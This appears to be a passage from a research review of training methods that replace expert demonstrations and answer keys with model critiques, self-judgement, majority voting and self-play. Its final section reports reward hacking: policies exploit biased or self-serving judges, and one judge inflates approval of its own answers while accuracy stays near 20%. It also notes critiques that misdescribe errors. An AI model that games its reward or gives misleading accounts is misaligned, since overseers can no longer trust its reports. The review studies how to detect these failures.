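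| RLTF-SD | Qwen3-235B | none required, but the judge can suggest fixes | yes, if a second attempt succeeds |
| RLTF-FM | Qwen3-235B | none required, but the judge can suggest fixes | yes, from predicting the critiques |
| SDPO with program output | the program that runs the code | none | yes |
| SDPO with its own correct attempts only | the policy | none | almost none |
| OPSD | a dataset of solutions | one per question | yes, but with the risks described above |
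| Feedback as a condition | GPT-5-nano | none required | none in the first stage, some in the second |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | the policy and the environment | none | yes, from rewritten actions |
| RetroAgent | the policy and the environment | none | yes, from progress estimates and lessons |

The best evidence that feedback without an expert can lead to a first correct solution comes from SDPO with program output. Hübotter and colleagues took nine programming problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts, and trained on each problem separately. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the original model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. After 321 attempts, SDPO solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved. On most of the hard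 problems, the teacher never succeeded at first, even with the feedback in view, so the policy wasn't simply copying a solution the teacher already had.

The nine problems are a small sample, and the experimenters kept only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved. The result also depends on detailed feedback from the program that checks each attempt. A failed test can show the input, the expected output and the line that crashed, while an answer key for a maths problem shows only that the final number is wrong. When all eight attempts at such a maths problem fail, SDPO's teacher receives no text that the student didn't already have.

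## Working without a stronger critic or an answer key

Critique-GRPO with GPT-4o as its critic still depends on a stronger model and an answer key. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B without one or both of these. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks, except in the last column, which leaves out AIME 2024 because it is so small. Dr.GRPO is a closer baseline than GRPO because Critique-GRPO builds on it.

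| Training | Source of the critique | Answer key | Average | Without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | yes | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr.GRPO | none | yes | 64.5 | 66.1 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict only | a program | yes | 66.0 | 66.4 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and answer | a program | yes | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| The same, with a weaker model's refinements | a program | yes | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, full critiques | GPT-4o | yes | 68.3 | 69.0 |
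| Critique-GRPO, full critiques | Qwen3-8B itself | yes | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, full critiques | Qwen3-8B itself | no | 66.1 | 67.9 |

### A critic no stronger than the policy

Performance barely fell when Qwen3-8B replaced GPT-4o as the critic of its own answers, though the critic could still read the correct answer. The paper's abstract reports that self-critique led GRPO by 16.7 points on AIME 2024, or five questions. The lead was 10 points with greedy decoding and 6.7 points when averaged over 32 attempts per question, which is the most reliable of the three figures. The same kind of average gives a lead of 3.4 points on AIME 2025.

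Other critics gave much the same result with Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the policy. The average was 46.8 with Llama-3.1-405B, 47.1 with GPT-4o and 48.0 with DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to write critiques, compared with 41.2 for GRPO. The critics differ in size by a factor of more than fifty, but the differences in average score are small enough to be due to chance.

DeepCritic-7B is about as large as the policy, but it was trained on critiques from a stronger model. According to *DeepCritic* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticised each step of a solution, then wrote a deeper critique that built on the first. It merged the two into one long critique, following two handwritten examples. The small model was fine-tuned on these critiques and then trained with reinforcement learning. The name of the version that Zhang and colleagues used also includes PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps that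 people labelled as right or wrong. Using DeepCritic therefore moves the expert's work to before the training run, much as buying demonstrations does.

Zhang and colleagues also had a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, refine the failed attempts after reading the verdict and the correct answer. Qwen3-8B trained on these refinements beat GRPO by 1.8 points, but three AIME questions account for 1.25 of those points. Entropy was higher than in the self-critique run, and accuracy was lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a policy's exploration matters more than the amount.

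### Taking away the answer key

Without the answer key, Qwen3-8B must classify each attempt as right or wrong itself. It then averages 66.09, with about half of the gain over GRPO remaining.

Zhang and colleagues list this run as having no external supervision, but the answer key still influenced it if they kept their usual rule of rejecting critiques that disagree with the checking program. They also report each run's best performance, and finding the best checkpoint requires questions with known answers. Reporting the best performance could also hide a later collapse, which is common in this kind of training. Qwen3-8B was a favourable case because it could solve nearly all the training questions after ordinary GRPO, so its judgements of its own work were probably mostly right. A weaker model would make more mistakes and be less able to recognise them.

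### How mistaken judgements reinforce themselves

Suppose six of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and two give the right one. With an answer key, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If the model grades the attempts itself, the misconception behind the wrong answer may lead it to approve the six and reject the two. The average reward is then 0.75, so each wrong attempt has an advantage of 0.25 and each right one −0.75. The update therefore makes the wrong answer even more common, and nothing in the process will correct it.

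Training a policy can also make its judge less accurate, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose half of the policy's wrong answers are careless and half are plausible, and the judge approves 10% of the careless ones and 90% of the plausible ones. It approves half of the wrong answers overall. If training reinforces answers in proportion to how often the judge approves them, 90% of the policy's wrong answers will then be plausible, and the judge will approve 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them.

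Zhang and colleagues destabilised training by swapping "correct" and "incorrect", which made every verdict false. A real self-judge is wrong only some of the time. Rahman and colleagues came closer to that situation by replacing part of the answer key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the kind of mistake a self-judge would make.

With up to 30% of the answers corrupted, most models did about as well as with a correct answer key. Qwen models still improved in maths and science with 70% corrupted, whereas Llama models got worse when 50% or more were. On maths, the Llama model's training reward was about the same however many answers were false, so the model was fitting wrong answers as easily as right ones. Qwen's results are weaker evidence of tolerance to corrupted answers, because random rewards have also raised Qwen2.5's maths scores. The corrupted answers also stayed the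 same throughout training, while a self-judge's mistakes can spread.

### Why self-correction often fails

Earlier methods prompted a model to review its own answer and try again. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, point out that these methods usually assumed a perfect verifier at test time to tell the model which answers needed work, and that performance often stalled without one. *Critique-RL* cites a 2024 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues whose title states that language models cannot yet self-correct reasoning.

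A model can lower its accuracy by reviewing its own answers. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its review spoils 10% of the right answers and fixes 30% of the wrong ones. It loses 8 and gains 6, so it ends with 78. At the same rates, a model that starts with 40 right loses 4 and gains 18, so it ends with 54. A more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, so keeping right answers intact matters more.

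More recent work still finds self-judgement unreliable. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models for three rounds and had the model from each round criticise the reasoning of the models from every round. The third-round Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.5% when criticising second-round reasoning but only 24.8% when criticising its own. They attribute the gap to training on critiques of older reasoning. But the models from rounds one and two did worse on third-round reasoning, scoring under 20%, so the remaining errors may have been harder to find.

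*S3Gym* (2026) compared the scores that agents gave their own actions with the rewards from the environment. The scores were less reliable when the reward depended on hidden rules, an opponent's strategy or the exact positions of several objects. Accurate self-judging was also a weak predictor of which agents improved, since a judgement only helps if the agent can turn it into a better strategy.

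### Training a critic without a stronger model

Xi and colleagues train a separate critic. An actor model answers a question, the critic writes a critique, and the actor answers again. Reinforcement learning updates only the critic, which starts from the same base model as the actor.

Rewarding the critic when the actor's second answer was right made it too cautious, and it tended to leave answers alone. Subtracting the first answer's reward had the same effect, because the critic cannot change the first answer. A third scheme gave 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic trained this way fixed more errors but also turned more correct answers into wrong ones.

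A made-up case shows why. The critic gives an answer a 50% chance of being right. If it objects, the actor will repair 30% of wrong answers and keep 60% of right ones.

| Reward | Expected reward for approving | Expected reward for objecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the second answer is right | 0.50 | 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 |
| 1 for a repair, 0.2 for a right answer kept | 0.10 | 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21 |

The critic learns to approve answers under one reward and to object to them under the other, but neither reward trains it to check whether an answer is right. In Xi and colleagues' runs, each reward made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

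Critique-RL therefore trains judgement before helpfulness. In the judgement stage, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the actor's answer agrees with the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. In the helpfulness stage, the reward is

R = (1 if the second answer is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict is right)

A KL penalty also keeps the critic close to the model from the judgement stage, so that it doesn't lose what it learned there.

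These are the actor's final scores with Qwen2.5-7B. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and CTRL is an earlier method that rewards a critic only for the actor's results.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2% |
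| Critique-RL, given true verdicts at test time | 63.1 | 90.4 | 78.3 | – |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02 points compares Critique-RL with having no critic. Its average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points. On AQuA, the fine-tuned critic made the actor worse, as in the arithmetic above. Misjudgement still lowers scores, since telling the critic which answers were wrong would add another 4.7 points on MATH and 12.5 on AQuA (bottom row).

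Both stages help, though neither is decisive. With Qwen2.5-3B, the full method scored 48.6 on MATH, compared with 47.6 without the judgement stage and 45.9 without the helpfulness stage. Repeating both stages raised the score to 51.0. The 7-billion-parameter critic added 9.4 and 2.0 points on two kinds of maths problem outside the training set.

Using a critic also takes more compute per question, because the system writes an answer, a critique and a second answer. Xi and colleagues report that this works better than using the same compute to generate three times as many answers without critiques and taking a majority vote.

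Critique-RL works without a stronger critic, but it still uses an answer key for the rewards in both stages. It also started with worked solutions, since the actor was fine-tuned on 21,973 reasoning traces and 12,000 refinements. At least in the preliminary experiments, the critic's own 6,000 starting examples came from an instruction-tuned model of the same size rather than a stronger one, and were filtered by whether the actor's second answer was right.

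Bao and colleagues use one model as both actor and critic. The model writes several corrections after each critique, and the critique's reward is the share that are right, so three right out of four gives a reward of 0.75. Their Qwen2.5-7B averaged 78.4 on four maths benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for the best competing method. They too use answer keys, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote their starting critiques.

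### Voting on the answer

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) replaces the answer key with a majority vote. The policy answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and the attempts that match it earn the reward. The vote is correct when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of attempts are right and no single wrong answer exceeds 10%, the vote will usually be correct.

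Voting does not help on the questions that led researchers to use demonstrations and critiques, where every attempt is wrong. Suppose five of eight wrong attempts share an answer. With an answer key, GRPO would give all eight the same reward and make no update. With voting, it gives those five an advantage of 0.375 and the other three −0.625, which trains the policy toward the wrong answer.

A policy can also earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on 1,024 questions and found that voting helped only the maths-specialised Qwen model. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while, then collapsed after 500 updates as it converged on a single output.

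Rewarding confidence failed in every setting tested. Yu and colleagues explain in their survey that such rewards are based on the idea that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and makes mistakes mainly because it is uncertain. But a confidence reward is just as high for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer.

Like other weak signals, voting improved Llama3.2-3B-Base only after Rahman and colleagues had fine-tuned it on explicit reasoning traces for 43,500 maths questions, all with correct final answers. The gains were larger when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training without an answer key therefore depended here on earlier training with a large set of demonstrations.

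### Generating the questions too

Self-play methods also need no question set. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of them get their rewards. In Absolute Zero, the model invents programming tasks and a computer runs the code, so the feedback is reliable but covers only what a program can execute. In R-Zero, one copy of the model invents problems, another solves them, and a majority vote supplies the answers.

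J-Zero adds a model that scores the solutions, so it can also train on writing and other tasks with no single right answer. Each cycle has three steps:

1. The challenger learns to write tasks on which the solver scores badly. Its reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a penalty for repetition.
2. The solver trains with GRPO on the tasks where its scores vary most, with the judge's score as the reward.
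3. The judge learns from pairs of answers whose order the method assumes in advance. It should prefer the solver's answer to the challenger's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one written in a single attempt.

The assumed order keeps the judge from just learning its own judgments, but that order was often wrong at first. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, the assembled ones won 21% of the time in the first cycle, more than half from the fourth cycle, and 70–80% later. The solver beat the challenger in 88% of comparisons at first and about 66% later.

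| Qwen3-4B-Base | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero peaked after two cycles, while J-Zero was still improving after ten. With a frozen judge, progress stopped after about three cycles, which supports Chu and colleagues' view that a fixed judge limits how much the solver can improve.

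The paper's "zero data" description does not count the data used to train J-Zero's initial judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model that learned from preferences curated by people and AI together. The version with this judge frozen achieved 82% of J-Zero's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so much of what J-Zero adds to R-Zero may come from outside preference data. Chu and colleagues also stop every method when its average benchmark score begins to fall. For checkable tasks, this requires answer keys, so a developer without them would not know when to stop.

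### What an overseer can trust

Model-written critiques began partly as a tool for people. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed using self-critiques to help human evaluators. Xi and colleagues place Critique-RL in the same line of work, scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise models on tasks that even people find hard.

In the training methods above, the critique goes to the policy, and usually no person reads it. Critique-RL rewards a correct verdict and a successful second answer, but it doesn't check whether the explanation is true. GPT-4o's critique of the cone problem reached the right verdict and led to the right answer, but it misdescribed the error. Such a critique would mislead a person who relied on it. Bao and colleagues penalise invented claims with hand-written rules, which can catch only the kinds of invention that the rule writers anticipated.

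The danger is greater when the judge's opinion is also the reward. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to prefer its own answers that it judged correct. On GSM8K, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. This inflation did not occur when the reward was an exact match with the answer key. The setup required answers in JSON, a data format, and accuracy was unusually low, whereas Chu and colleagues measured 87% on GSM8K for the base model of the same size. The judge therefore had far more wrong answers to approve than it would in normal use. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which had approved only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, compared with 65% for Qwen.

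Training a model on its own evaluations can fail late, after accuracy has improved. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy first rose when a model was rewarded based on its evaluation of its own answers, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. For a set of 4,000 questions, that would mean 40 answers, so a developer who can't obtain a full answer key may still be able to obtain enough answers.

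General benchmarks can miss reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave judges deliberate biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. The policies learned to exploit these biases and got worse at the tasks they were training on, but some policies' scores fell very little on Arena-Hard, a general test of open-ended requests.

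A judge that reasons before it scores seems harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored well with a larger model that served as the gold standard. But that model is a judge too, and the policies may have found answers that both judges overrate. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly, which could reflect either a real improvement or the discovery of a way to exploit the judges.

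Debate is another approach. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains two copies of a policy to argue before a weaker, fixed judge, and reports less reward hacking. It measures hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth during training. Measuring that fall requires an answer key, though the policy's reward doesn't use one.

An overseer without an answer key can have people check a random sample of answers at regular intervals and compare the results with the judge's approval rate. A hundred checks would easily reveal a gap like the one between 94% and 20%. They would not reliably detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%, because the margin of error is about six points. With 1,000 checks, it is about two points.
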